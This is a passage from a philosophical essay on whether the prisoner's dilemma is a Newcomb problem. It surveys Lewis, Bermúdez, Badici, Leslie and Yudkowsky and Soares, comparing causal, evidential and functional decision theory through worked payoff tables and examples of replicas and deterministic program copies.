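Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In the usual telling, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if he expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Philosophers call taking the opaque box alone "one-boxing" and taking both "two-boxing". The agent's table has the standard payoffs, with one-boxing in place of cooperating and the two predictions in place of the other player's moves.

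Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that this is more than a resemblance, and that a prisoner's dilemma simply is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. He starts by retelling the dilemma with boxes. Each prisoner can take a transparent box containing $1,000, which counts as defecting. A prisoner who leaves the box gets no reward for it, but his partner receives $1,000,000. These rules produce the standard payoffs, and each prisoner's situation comes down to three facts:

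1. He can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. He may also get a million, but nothing he does now has any effect on whether he gets it.
3. He will get the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand.

The first two facts also hold in Newcomb's problem. The third becomes "he will get the million if and only if someone predicts that he will leave his thousand". Lewis removes this difference in stages.

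He first argues that the timing of the prediction in Newcomb's problem doesn't matter, as long as the agent cannot affect the prediction. Making it in advance is one way to ensure this, but the predictor could also make it during or after her choice. Nobody even has to make a prediction, since a machine could run a process whose outcome would justify one, and release the money accordingly, without anyone forming a belief about the agent.

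The best process of this kind is simulation, which means making a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of her predicament, and seeing whether it takes the thousand. Lewis says the replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. The easiest replica to find is another person facing the same choice, such as the other prisoner. If the other prisoner is the replica, the agent gets her million if and only if he leaves his thousand, which is the third fact about the prisoner's dilemma.

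One objection to the last step is that another person is usually a bad simulation. Lewis agrees that the other prisoner is probably not a very exact replica, but he replies that Newcomb's problem never needed a good predictor. The problem is interesting because two conceptions of rationality disagree about it, and they disagree even when the predictor does only slightly better than chance. Lewis also points out that the replica need not be rational. Davis's version of the symmetry argument considers players who are alike because they are both rational, but players can also be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality.

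Lewis also wanted to answer people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too outlandish to teach us anything. Prisoner's dilemmas are common, so if he is right, Newcomb problems are common too. José Luis Bermúdez, who rejects Lewis's identity claim, has since argued that cases with the structure of Newcomb's problem never actually arise. Gallow, reviewing the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, found this position surprising at first. In prisoner's dilemma experiments with real twins, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, twins cooperate more often than strangers do, but nobody seems to think they reason their way to cooperation by the arguments philosophers discuss.

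### Why the causal decision theorist defects

A player who cannot affect her replica needs only two of Lewis's dependency hypotheses: that the replica cooperates whatever she does, and that the replica defects whatever she does. Let \(p\) be her credence in the first.

| | Replica cooperates (\(p\)) | Replica defects (\(1-p\)) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $1,000,000 | $0 | \(1{,}000{,}000\,p\) |
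| **Defect** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | \(1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\) |

The entry for defecting comes from \(1{,}001{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-p)\). Defecting is exactly $1,000 ahead for every value of \(p\). (The margin is constant because a defector gains the same $1,000 in both columns. In other prisoner's dilemmas it is \(p(T-R) + (1-p)(P-S)\), which varies with \(p\) but is always positive.)

It may seem that this calculation ignores the resemblance between the players. In fact the resemblance affects \(p\). Suppose the replica has a 0.99 chance of matching her whichever act she chooses. If she is inclined to cooperate, she should expect the replica to cooperate as well. If \(x\) is her credence that she will end up cooperating, then \(p = 0.99x + 0.01(1-x)\), and the causal values change as she makes up her mind:

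| Her credence that she will cooperate | \(p\) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

As a player becomes more inclined to cooperate, she gains evidence that her replica will cooperate too, but at every stage she would still get $1,000 more by defecting. A causal decision theorist can therefore fully accept the correlation and still favor defection. She treats the correlation as evidence about what the replica will choose, which her own choice does not affect.

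The calculation relies heavily on the assumption that neither player influences the other. A less confident player might consider two further dependency hypotheses, that the replica would do whatever she did and that the replica would do the opposite. If she gives credence \(m\) to the first of these and none to the second, defecting is better by \(1{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,m\). So a causal decision theorist should cooperate if she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that her choice would cause the replica to make the same choice. Someone who feels drawn to cooperating in the story may not believe that the rooms are sealed.

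### How good must the replica be?

An evidential decision theorist uses the probability of a match conditional on each act. Let \(r\) be that probability, and assume for now that it is the same for both acts. Then cooperating is worth \(1{,}000{,}000\,r\), and defecting is worth

\[
1{,}001{,}000\,(1-r) + 1{,}000\,r = 1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,r.
\]

Cooperating is better when \(2{,}000{,}000\,r > 1{,}001{,}000\), that is, when \(r > 0.5005\).

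| \(r\) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The two figures for \(r = 0.99\) also appear in the table of causal values above. The evidential decision theorist takes the value of cooperating from the row where the player is sure she will cooperate, and the value of defecting from the row where she is sure she will defect. The causal decision theorist compares only values from the same row.

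Lewis derived the 0.5005 figure. In his general formula, the threshold is half the sum of one and the ratio of the small prize to the large one. The threshold is so low here because the $1,000,000 prize is a thousand times the $1,000 one. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, calculates that if the opaque box might contain only $1,100, the predictor would have to be right more than 95.45% of the time.

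Lewis averages the probability of a match given that the agent takes her thousand (defects) and the probability of a match given that she leaves it (cooperates). He does not assume that the two are equal. The averaging matters if, for example, a player thinks the replica has a 0.9 chance of cooperating whatever she does. She can then be 90% confident of a match if she cooperates, but only 10% confident if she defects. The average is 0.5, which reflects the fact that her choice is no evidence of the replica's.

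Jordan Howard Sobel made a related point in 1985, which Badici discusses. Suppose a player is 99% sure that she will defect and, on independent grounds, 99% sure that the other player will defect. Her overall credence in a match is \(0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01\), or about 98%. But her cooperating would be no evidence that he had cooperated, so even conditional on cooperating, she should give his cooperation a probability of 0.01. Evidential decision theorists would tell her to defect, because defecting has an expected value of $11,000 and cooperating $10,000. Sobel concluded that not every prisoner's dilemma in which the players are nearly certain to match is a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor. Badici accepts this but denies that it is an objection to Lewis, for whom a good replica has to reason similarly, not just probably do the same thing.

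Even if a replica does reason similarly, an evidential decision theorist might still defect. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt describes how Ellery Eells's approach applies to a twin prisoner's dilemma due to Bas van Fraassen. The players' choices are highly correlated because their beliefs and desires are. But a player who is aware of her own beliefs and desires already has the information about the other player that her choice would have given her.

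Suppose both players have the same inclination, and each acts against it, independently, one time in two hundred. Someone who does not know the inclination should expect their choices to match about 99% of the time. But if a player notices that she is inclined to cooperate, she can infer that the replica is too, and so has a 0.995 chance of cooperating. That chance is the same even if she defects, because the two act against their inclination independently. Once she knows her inclination, her choice is no longer evidence about the replica's, and evidential decision theorists agree with causal ones that she should defect.

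This reply works if the correlation comes from a shared inclination that the players can observe before they choose. It fails if their slips are also correlated, or if they share a way of reasoning whose conclusion neither knows until she reaches it. In those cases a player can know a good deal about herself and still learn something about the replica from her own choice.

Suppose, then, that \(r\) is 0.99 given everything she knows. No outcome is impossible, so the evidential decision theorist gives positive credence to the outcome where the player defects and the replica cooperates, and counts it. That outcome contributes $10,010 of the $11,000 expected value she assigns to defecting. She still recommends cooperating, and the causal decision theorist still recommends defecting. They disagree only about how much weight the mismatched outcomes should get. In assessing defection, the evidential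 decision theorist gives the replica's cooperation a weight of 0.01, while the causal decision theorist gives it a weight of \(p\), which may be as high as 0.99.

So the impossibility of the mismatched outcomes cannot be the whole of the dispute about the twin. People who reject the dominance argument because two cells are out of reach still have to say what is wrong with it when those cells are merely unlikely. And a defender of defecting who points out that no real twin is perfect has not answered the evidential objection, which applies from \(r = 0.5005\) upwards. (Logical decision theorists need to know more than \(r\), because for them the correlation matters only so far as it comes from a computation that the two players share.)

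### Is it still a prisoner's dilemma?

Bermúdez thinks that a player who is confident the other will choose as she does is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Badici divides Bermúdez's 2013 argument into two parts, the first of which is about what a player has to know. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is confident that she will get the million if and only if something predicts that she will leave her thousand. In the prisoner's dilemma, she knows from the rules only that she will get the million if and only if the other player leaves his thousand. For the prisoner's dilemma to become Newcomb's problem, she must also be confident that the other player is similar enough to her to serve as a simulation of her.

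The second part is that a player in a prisoner's dilemma can take all four outcomes seriously. If she is highly confident of a match, she regards the two mismatched outcomes as practically impossible, so she cannot believe that she is in a prisoner's dilemma. Thus the knowledge that makes her situation a Newcomb problem also prevents it from being a prisoner's dilemma. Bermúdez repeated the point in 2015, writing that on Lewis's assumptions the mismatched outcomes are not "live possibilities".

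Céspedes (2013) replied within the year, in *There are replicas and replicas*, that Bermúdez's argument is unsound and Lewis was right. The title comes from a passage in which Lewis goes on to say that some replicas are more reliable than others.

Badici, who calls Lewis's claim the "one-problem thesis", also defends it by appealing to unreliable replicas. He rejects the first part of Bermúdez's argument. Lewis's generalized condition is that the agent gets her million if and only if "a certain potentially predictive process" has a particular outcome. Bermúdez treats this as a statement about one given process, so he needs a further premise to connect that process with the other player's choice. Badici reads it as saying that the condition is true of *some* process. The other player's choice is such a process, even if it predicts poorly, so the prisoner's dilemma meets the condition without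 assuming that the players are very similar.

This reading fits Lewis's text better than Bermúdez's does, since Lewis explicitly allows "some very imperfect and very unreliable replica". But it leaves open how unreliable the replica can be. If the other player's choice carried no information about the agent's, it is hard to see how it could justify a prediction. Badici thinks it is enough that both players know they are rational and in symmetrical circumstances, but that may be very little information, since the symmetry argument is weak for strangers. Lewis called even such a case a version of Newcomb's problem, though he described it as a "non-problem" because every conception of rationality recommends defecting.

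Even if the thesis holds at that limit, Bermúdez's objection doesn't remove the disagreement about dominance. Evidential and causal decision theorists already disagree when \(r\) is 0.6. At that value the player expects a mismatch four times in ten, so she can take the mismatched outcomes seriously.

The second part of the argument, which Badici calls questionable but does not pursue, also has a problem. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a review of the 2015 volume containing Bermúdez's chapter, Schmidt-Petri observes that most people think a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between rational players has only one live outcome, mutual defection. They don't conclude that the players have no game to play. If a prisoner's dilemma needed four live outcomes, two players who were sure of each other's rationality could never be in one. This seems a good reply, and it doesn't depend on which choice is rational,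 because any theory that singles out one rational choice will leave such players with a single live outcome.

Bermúdez has a second argument, which doesn't rely on the players' confidence. Decision theorists study *parametric* choices, in which only the agent's own act varies and the environment fixes everything else. Game theorists study *strategic* choices, in which what is rational for each player depends on what the others choose. Bermúdez says that the prisoner's dilemma is strategic and Newcomb's problem is not, because the predictor in effect knows what the agent will do, has no preferences over the outcomes, and does not really choose, since the agent's act determines what the predictor does.

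Badici answers each of these. A reliable predictor may still be wrong, so he need not know what the agent will do. The agent's act does not cause the prediction, and the predictor could have predicted otherwise. Someone trying to predict correctly presumably prefers the two outcomes in which he is right. The last answer is a little strained, since Lewis allows the predictor to be a machine without preferences. But it isn't clear that this distinction matters for the choice between cooperating and defecting, because neither the causal nor the evidential formula uses the other party's preferences, except as evidence about what he will do.

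### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers argue more bluntly that they tend to leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. They ask why two-boxers aren't rich if two-boxers are so smart. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, quoted in Elga's dialogue *Newcomb University*, says that one-boxing will enrich us "as surely as water will wet us".

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the opaque box was already empty when they chose. The predictor, he says, had reserved the million for people he expected to choose irrationally, and those people would have been even richer if they had taken both boxes. James Joyce, who defended causal decision theory in a 1999 book, accepts that a two-boxer may wish she had been the kind of person whom the predictor expects to take one box, but says she should still take both once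 the boxes are in front of her.

The same exchange is possible about replicas. Imagine 2,000 players, half of whom cooperate, each facing a replica with a 0.99 chance of matching. Typical results would be:

| | Replica cooperated | Replica defected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000 cooperators** | 990 players get $1,000,000 | 10 players get $0 | $990,000 |
| **1,000 defectors** | 10 players get $1,001,000 | 990 players get $1,000 | $11,000 |

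Overall, the cooperators earned ninety times as much as the defectors. But among players whose replica cooperated, the defectors earned $1,000 more than the cooperators, and the same was true among players whose replica defected. Causal decision theorists say that it is only fair to compare players whose replicas made the same choice, because a player cannot choose what her replica does. The cooperators did better overall because most of them had replicas that cooperated.

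Figures like these are not enough to settle whether to compare the options column by column or on average. For the student deciding whether to study, not studying is also better in each column but worse on average. Everyone goes by the averages in her case, because studying affects whether she passes. The causal decision theorist goes by the columns in the twin case, because cooperating doesn't affect what the replica chooses. An evidential decision theorist goes by the averages in both cases.

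Two-boxers can, however, show that one-boxers should not always treat being richer as evidence of being rational. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer, Chloe, tells a one-boxer, Erica, that the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. When Erica is unmoved, Chloe reminds her of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. A player who can see what is in the boxes learns nothing about their contents from her own choice, so evidential decision theorists also recommend taking both. Yet if the predictor is reliable, people who leave a visible thousand dollars behind will usually end up richer than people who take it. Similarly, an evidential decision theorist will tell a player who sees her replica's move before making her own to defect, even if players who cooperate after looking are richer on average.

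That is a fair point against evidential decision theorists, but not against everyone who recommends one-boxing. Functional decision theorists take only one box in the transparent game too, because they evaluate the policy that the predictor was responding to.

Lewis himself did not think that his reply should convince a one-boxer. He asked whether a predictor could do to evidential decision theorists what the usual one does to causal decision theorists. Imagine that the predictor announces that he will leave a million just when he predicts that the agent will make whichever choice is irrational by evidential standards, and that she is convinced he has predicted correctly. There are three possibilities:

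- The irrational choice is taking one box. Then taking one box is nearly conclusive evidence of a million, so by evidential standards it is rational.
- The irrational choice is taking both boxes. Then taking both is nearly conclusive evidence of a million, so it is rational.
- The two choices are tied and neither is irrational. Then the predictor never leaves a million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and they are not tied.

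Each possibility contradicts itself, so no such predictor can exist. An evidential decision theorist therefore never has to say, when she chooses, that she expects irrational people to get the riches. She can consistently keep treating riches as a sign of rationality, and a causal decision theorist can consistently deny that they are. Lewis called this a standoff. Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), also defends the view that the argument does not settle whether causal decision theory is adequate.

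The averages in the table are taken across 2,000 players who each play once. One player's average over many rounds would belong to a different problem. Schmidt-Petri, in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, accepts Lewis's identification and uses it to apply results from game theory, concluding that the agent should take both boxes if she plays once, but only one if she plays an indefinite number of times. In repeated play, what a player does in one round can affect what the other does in later rounds, so a causal decision theorist may also have a reason to cooperate, a reason that the 2,000 players lack.

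### Cooperating only when a match is certain

If the replicas in the table were perfect, the two groups of ten players would disappear. A causal decision theorist could no longer point to defectors who had cooperative replicas and earned more. She would have to say that each cooperator *would have* earned $1,001,000 by defecting, although nobody ever earns that amount. Some people find the reply much less convincing in this form. One might try to respect both reactions by defecting whenever there is any chance of a mismatch and cooperating when \(r\) is exactly 1.

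The corresponding view of Newcomb's problem has had supporters. Leslie (1991) reports that many people think the problem would vanish if the agent could be certain. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* says that Nozick defended taking one box when the predictor is infallible, although he generally favoured taking both.

Leslie's own example shows how much weight the view puts on the difference between near certainty and certainty. He imagines having faced the two boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing at random at the last moment, against a Professor Laplace who has never been wrong. The historical Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 20,001/20,002 that the next prediction will also be right. By the evidential calculation, one-boxing is then worth about $999,950 and two-boxing about $1,050, but someone who one-boxes only when \(r\) is 1 would still take both boxes.

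Neither of the two main theories supports a change of verdict at that point. For an evidential decision theorist, the advantage of cooperating grows smoothly with \(r\) and is positive once \(r\) exceeds 0.5005. For a causal decision theorist, defecting is $1,000 better at every value of \(r\), including 1. The view therefore needs its own principle. The natural candidate is to cross out the impossible cells of the table and apply dominance only if no cells were crossed out. With a perfect replica, the remaining outcomes are $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting.

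This principle is consistent, but it makes the decision depend on a tiny difference in probability. Under it, defecting counts as $1,000 better when \(r\) is 0.999999, but cooperating counts as $999,000 better when \(r\) is 1. A player who followed the principle would also never have reason to cooperate in practice, because nobody has grounds for complete certainty about what another person will do.

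A defender could reply that the principle is about impossibility, and that a credence of 1 is the wrong test for it. The two can come apart. A dart thrown at a board has probability zero of hitting any particular mathematical point, but it hits one. Conversely, a mismatch might be impossible without the player being sure that it is. Suppose she gives credence \(q\) to the hypothesis that something guarantees a match, and the rest of her credence to the hypothesis that the other player is an ordinary replica. On the view in question, cooperating is $999,000 better if the first hypothesis is true, and defecting is $1,000 better if the second is. If she weighs these differences by her credences, she should cooperate when

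\[
999{,}000\,q > 1{,}000\,(1-q),
\]

that is, when \(q\) is greater than 0.001.

This removes the jump, but it also changes the view, because the match probability no longer decides what a player should do. Two players can both put \(r\) at 0.99 and still have reason to choose differently. One knows that her replica is an ordinary person with a good record of matching her, so \(q\) is zero and she should defect. The other gives 0.98 credence to a guaranteed match and 0.02 to an opponent who in effect tosses a fair coin, so she should cooperate, by a margin of $979,000.

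So cooperating only when \(r\) is exactly 1 is hard to defend, but cooperating when the players are linked in a way that rules out a mismatch is easier to defend. Sandgren and Williamson's selective version of causal decision theory is a view of this sort, in which the laws of nature rule out the mismatch. Anyone who holds such a view has to explain why an unbreakable link matters so much more than a very reliable one, when the player has no causal influence over the other's choice in either case.

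## Two exact copies of one deterministic reasoner

A replica may choose out of character next time, however good its record. Suppose instead that both players are runs of the same computer program. The program is deterministic, so the same input always leads to the same output. Both runs receive exactly the same input: the same rules, simulated room and two buttons. Each run wants money for itself and doesn't care how much the other gets. They run on machines so far apart that no signal can travel between them before both have moved.

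If the program computes the function \(f\) and both players receive the input \(x\), each player's move is \(f(x)\). A function has only one value for each input, so the moves must match. Random numbers from an ordinary computer routine don't change this, since both runs start the routine from the same seed and draw the same number. The players could choose differently if their inputs differed. For example, if one room had a 1 on its door and the other a 2, the program might have the player in room 1 cooperate and the player in room 2 defect. So a match is guaranteed only if neither player can tell which of the two she is.

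The guarantee also assumes that both machines work. A faulty chip might make one of them press "defect" after its program has returned "cooperate". Such a malfunction is logically possible, because logic rules out only \(f(x)\) having two values. We assume the player is certain that neither machine will malfunction.

### The argument for cooperating

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce functional decision theory with this case, which they call the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma. Their agent reasons roughly as follows:

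1. My twin and I are following the same course of reasoning, namely this one.
2. The question is how this reasoning should conclude.
3. If it concludes that cooperating is better, we both cooperate and I get $1,000,000.
4. If it concludes that defecting is better, we both defect and I get $1,000.
5. I would be better off with $1,000,000.
6. So this reasoning concludes that I should cooperate.

Line 1 replaces the symmetry argument's premise about common rationality. The new premise is much stronger because a mistake in the program will show up in both rooms, as with two copies of MIRROR.

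In line 2, the agent asks which answer the function should return, whereas a causal decision theorist asks which button to press, given whatever the twin presses. Lines 3 and 4 then follow from the set-up, and the argument never uses the lone defector's payoff of $1,001,000.

Line 5 appeals only to self-interest. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) stress that such an agent doesn't care about her opponent's payoff. She cooperates because joint cooperation gives her a higher payoff than joint defection. When she reaches line 6, she is drawing the conclusion of her reasoning rather than predicting it, and her twin reaches line 6 too.

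An evidential decision theorist also cooperates here, because her cooperating would be good news about what her twin does. But functional decision theorists agree with causal ones that good news is not in itself a reason to act, so they have to explain how a twin differs from something that merely correlates with the agent's choice.

### Two calculators

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are both working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, the other will too, even if their designs differ and neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to illustrate subjunctive dependence, the link between systems that compute the same function. Each calculator's output depends on the sum, not on the other calculator.

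Subjunctive dependence doesn't require a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a calculator built on the other side of the universe, by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently, would also show 7336. Spohn, by contrast, looked for a common cause to connect two players' choices.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this relation with two others. In the first, a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows. What she writes depends causally on the display, and they count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. In the second, the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Neither color depends on the other, and they don't both depend on a shared function.

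Functional decision theorists don't treat every correlation as a reason to act. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The simplest version of evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute her decision. She cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma because her twin computes the same decision she does.

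### Where the two theories intervene

A causal graph represents each variable as a point and draws arrows from causes to effects. To suppose that a variable had a different value, one cuts the arrows leading into it, sets the value, and recalculates everything downstream. Let \(F\) be the output of the shared function, \(A\) the agent's move, \(O\) the other player's move and \(U\) her payoff:

\[
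A \leftarrow F \rightarrow O, \qquad A \rightarrow U \leftarrow O.
\]

\(F\) is a mathematical fact, not an event, so a purely causal graph would omit it. Including it makes the difference between the theories easier to see. Let \(p\) be the agent's credence that the other player cooperates.

| | Causal decision theory | Functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Variable she sets** | Her own move, \(A\) | The function's output, \(F\) |
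| **What changes with it** | \(A\) and \(U\) | \(A\), \(O\) and \(U\) |
| **What stays fixed** | \(F\) and \(O\) | Everything that doesn't depend on \(F\) |
| **Value of cooperating** | \(1{,}000{,}000\,p\) | $1,000,000 |
| **Value of defecting** | \(1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\) | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the philosopher C. S. Peirce's distinction between a *type* and its *tokens* to describe the difference. The word "the" is one type, but it has many tokens on this page. The two moves are tokens of one type, the output of \(f\) on \(x\). A causal decision theorist imagines changing one token, while a functional decision theorist imagines changing the type.

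Yudkowsky and Soares object that changing only \(A\) means imagining that the agent's body departs from her decision function. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, even though the sum is still 7336.

The calculator comparison supports them less than they suggest. If we saw a calculator showing 3159, we would conclude that it was broken, not that every other calculator was showing 3159 too. We would hold the arithmetic fixed and let only that one display vary, much as a causal decision theorist lets only her own move vary. A functional decision theorist can answer that a deliberating player wants to know what a working reasoner should conclude, not what would happen if she malfunctioned. That is a good answer, but it relies on the difference that came up with Howard's two students. Unlike the answer to a sum, what it is rational to do may depend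 on what one stands to gain.

### Is defecting still the dominant act?

A functional decision theorist agrees that defecting pays $1,000 more in each column of the standard table. But the row and column cannot vary independently, because the output of the shared function determines both.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore deny that dominance gives causal decision theorists an independent argument. Showing that one act dominates another means comparing what would happen under each, which requires a method of supposing that the agent acts differently. Each method has its own notion of dominance, and cooperating does better under the functional notion.

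We can make this concrete by repairing the table, as the student repaired hers. A functional decision theorist needs states that stay the same whichever output her function has. For a player who isn't sure what she is facing, three such states are:

| | Other player runs the same program on the same input | Other player would cooperate regardless | Other player would defect regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
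| **Cooperate** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Defect** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neither act dominates in this table. If the player is certain she is facing an exact copy, only the left column remains, and there cooperating pays $999,000 more than defecting. Defecting is then dominated in the functional sense.

A causal decision theorist will not accept the left column as a single state. She will say that it combines two possibilities, one in which the program makes the other player cooperate and one in which it makes the other player defect, and that she can't influence which is true. If we split the column this way, defecting is $1,000 better in both halves. So how we draw the columns depends on what we think would change if she acted differently. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that causal dominance merely restates the causal method, but functional dominance merely restates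 the functional method for the same reason.

### Ensuring without causing

The philosopher John Leslie had already defended cooperating with a copy in 1991, on different grounds. The narrator of *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* walks up to what looks like a gigantic mirror, puts out a hand and touches flesh. The universe turns out to be deterministic and symmetrical, and he has met his double. Whenever he throws a stone at a bird on his side, his double throws one too, and a second bird dies.

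The narrator can *ensure* that the second bird dies, since if he were to throw a stone, his double would throw one as well. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and says that it is as good as causing for getting things done. Each of the two quasi-causes what the other does. The double throws the second stone himself, so Leslie doesn't claim that the narrator causes the second death. Similarly, if snakes creep up on both of them, each runs because he fears the snake on his own side.

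Leslie then describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are minutes of freedom. The player faces a computer that simulates her and her surroundings so well that its screen looks like a mirror. She bites her tongue, waves her arms, and suddenly reaches for a button while pretending to be busy blowing her nose. The figure on the screen does the same every time. He expects that anyone who had watched this for hours would cooperate.

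Leslie thinks the dominance argument goes wrong by treating the two choices as disconnected. To show how easily this happens, he replaces the computer with an actor who watches the player and tries to imitate her. Her move now influences the actor's, though imperfectly. We can still draw a four-cell table in which defecting does better in both columns, but defecting for that reason would usually earn her a thousand minutes instead of a million.

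The actor's case, like the student's, shows that a four-cell table proves nothing if the act influences the state. A causal decision theorist can explain why the table misleads in the actor's case by pointing out that he responds to what he sees the player do. She cannot say this of the replica. Leslie needs the claim that ensuring is as good as causing, which depends on his conditional, "if I threw, he would throw". He says that the double could not fail to throw, given that he really is a double. Everyone can accept that, but they disagree about whether he would still have been a double if the narrator had acted differently. A causal decision theorist who holds the far side of the universe fixed will say that he would not.

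Leslie's relation partly resembles subjunctive dependence. A person can quasi-cause others to behave as she does if similar factors produce the behavior in each of them, but she can't quasi-cause the factors themselves. If a gene produced both a habit and a disease, someone who took up the habit would not quasi-cause her identical twin to have the disease. Unlike subjunctive dependence, quasi-causation doesn't require a shared function. Leslie would apply the word even to two similar marbles that rebound at similar speeds, although he sees little point in doing so. He also allows it to come in degrees, down to very weak tendencies. The functional account is narrower and identifies exactly what the copies have in common.

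### An algorithm has only one output

Logical decision theorists leave out the mismatched outcomes because one function cannot return two answers to the same input. But a deterministic program has only one possible answer to a given input, so if \(f(x)\) is in fact "defect", joint cooperation is also impossible. Anyone who excludes impossible outcomes should then exclude joint cooperation too, which leaves only joint defection and nothing to compare it with.

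For a player whose program will in fact return "defect", but who doesn't know this yet, the theories treat the four outcomes as follows:

| | Logically possible for this program? | Counted in CDT? | Counted in LDT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Only she cooperates** | No | Yes | No |
| **Only she defects** | No | Yes | No |
| **Both defect** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three of the four outcomes are impossible if both machines work, but logical decision theorists still count one of those three. So impossibility alone can't explain why they exclude the other two.

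Yudkowsky accepts the premise of this objection. He says that all but one of an algorithm's options are logically impossible, just like 2 + 2 equaling 5. An agent might try to avoid the problem by supposing that she runs some other function, rather than that her own function has another output. That supposition isn't contradictory, since she could have had a different program. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this proposal for Newcomb's problem and find that it doesn't help. With copies, the difficulty is that the twin still runs the original program. To get the twin to match, the agent has to imagine that the twin behaves as if the original function had a different output, which is the supposition she was trying to avoid.

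Yudkowsky replies that some impossibilities are easier to see than others. Someone who hasn't noticed that 7 × 13 = 91 can suppose that 91 is prime and reason sensibly from that for a while. But if she supposes that 91 is prime on some occasions and composite on others, we can see the mistake without factoring. Yudkowsky calls the first kind of impossibility "opaque" and describes the second kind as "transparently" impossible. While a player is deliberating, she doesn't know whether her function returns "cooperate" or "defect", so she can seriously consider both. But she can already see that it won't return one answer in her room and the other in her twin's.

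This is a reasonable way to treat a player who is still undecided. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians readily reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. A player can reason about her own output in a similar way.

But if she already knows that she will cooperate, she knows that joint defection is impossible too. Yudkowsky asks why she would still be deliberating. He reports that some logical decision theorists see no reason for an algorithm to imagine a world it already knows to be impossible, though he says they disagree about this. This view also fits poorly with Fiona, the agent Yudkowsky and Soares use to illustrate FDT. Fiona is almost certain that she will take one box in Newcomb's problem, and so almost certain that it contains the million. She still works out what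 would happen if she took both. To do this, she sets aside her confidence about her own choice, supposes that her function had a different output, and concludes that the box would probably be empty.

The functional calculation depends on the rule that if we suppose the output changes in one place, we must suppose it changes everywhere. It doesn't depend on the agent's being ignorant of her output. Yudkowsky's example of 91 shows that this rule is sensible for someone making suppositions about a function, but not that a player should be making suppositions about one. Yudkowsky grants that a causal decision theorist could claim to be imagining only that a physical variable changes, without thinking about any algorithm. She would be imagining a machine pressing a button that its program didn't select. She is certain this won't happen, but it isn't a contradiction. The charge of transparent impossibility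 applies to someone who supposes that one function has two values, and a causal decision theorist need not suppose that.

The distinction therefore answers the charge that logical decision theorists are inconsistent, because they can count both matched outcomes and exclude the mismatched ones without treating like cases differently. But the distinction doesn't give causal decision theorists a reason to stop counting the mismatched outcomes.

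### Why counterpossibles are hard

A *counterpossible* is a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible. If \(f(x)\) is "defect", then "if \(f(x)\) were 'cooperate', I would get $1,000,000" is a counterpossible. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so we could equally well conclude that she would get nothing. An agent choosing between acts needs a theory on which some counterpossibles are true and others are false.

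Some claims about what would follow from a logical impossibility do seem better than others. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of P = NP, which says roughly that if a computer can check a solution to a problem quickly, it can also find one quickly. It seems right to say that internet cryptography would fail if P = NP were true, and this would still seem right if someone proved P = NP false. The paper examines two ways to make such judgments precise for updateless decision theory (UDT), another logical decision theory.

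Their first attempt uses graphs like the one above, with a point for the agent's algorithm and arrows to everything that depends on it. We can then calculate the value of each output almost as a causal decision theorist would. The graph is easy to draw for two exact copies, but someone still has to recognize that both machines run the same algorithm, which is harder if one version is written in another programming language or disguised.

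The graph is harder to draw when the connection is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the standard payoffs, cooperating should be worth $800,000 and defecting $201,000. The graph gives these figures only if it shows that the opponent's move depends on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. A method that only searches for exact copies will not find this structure.

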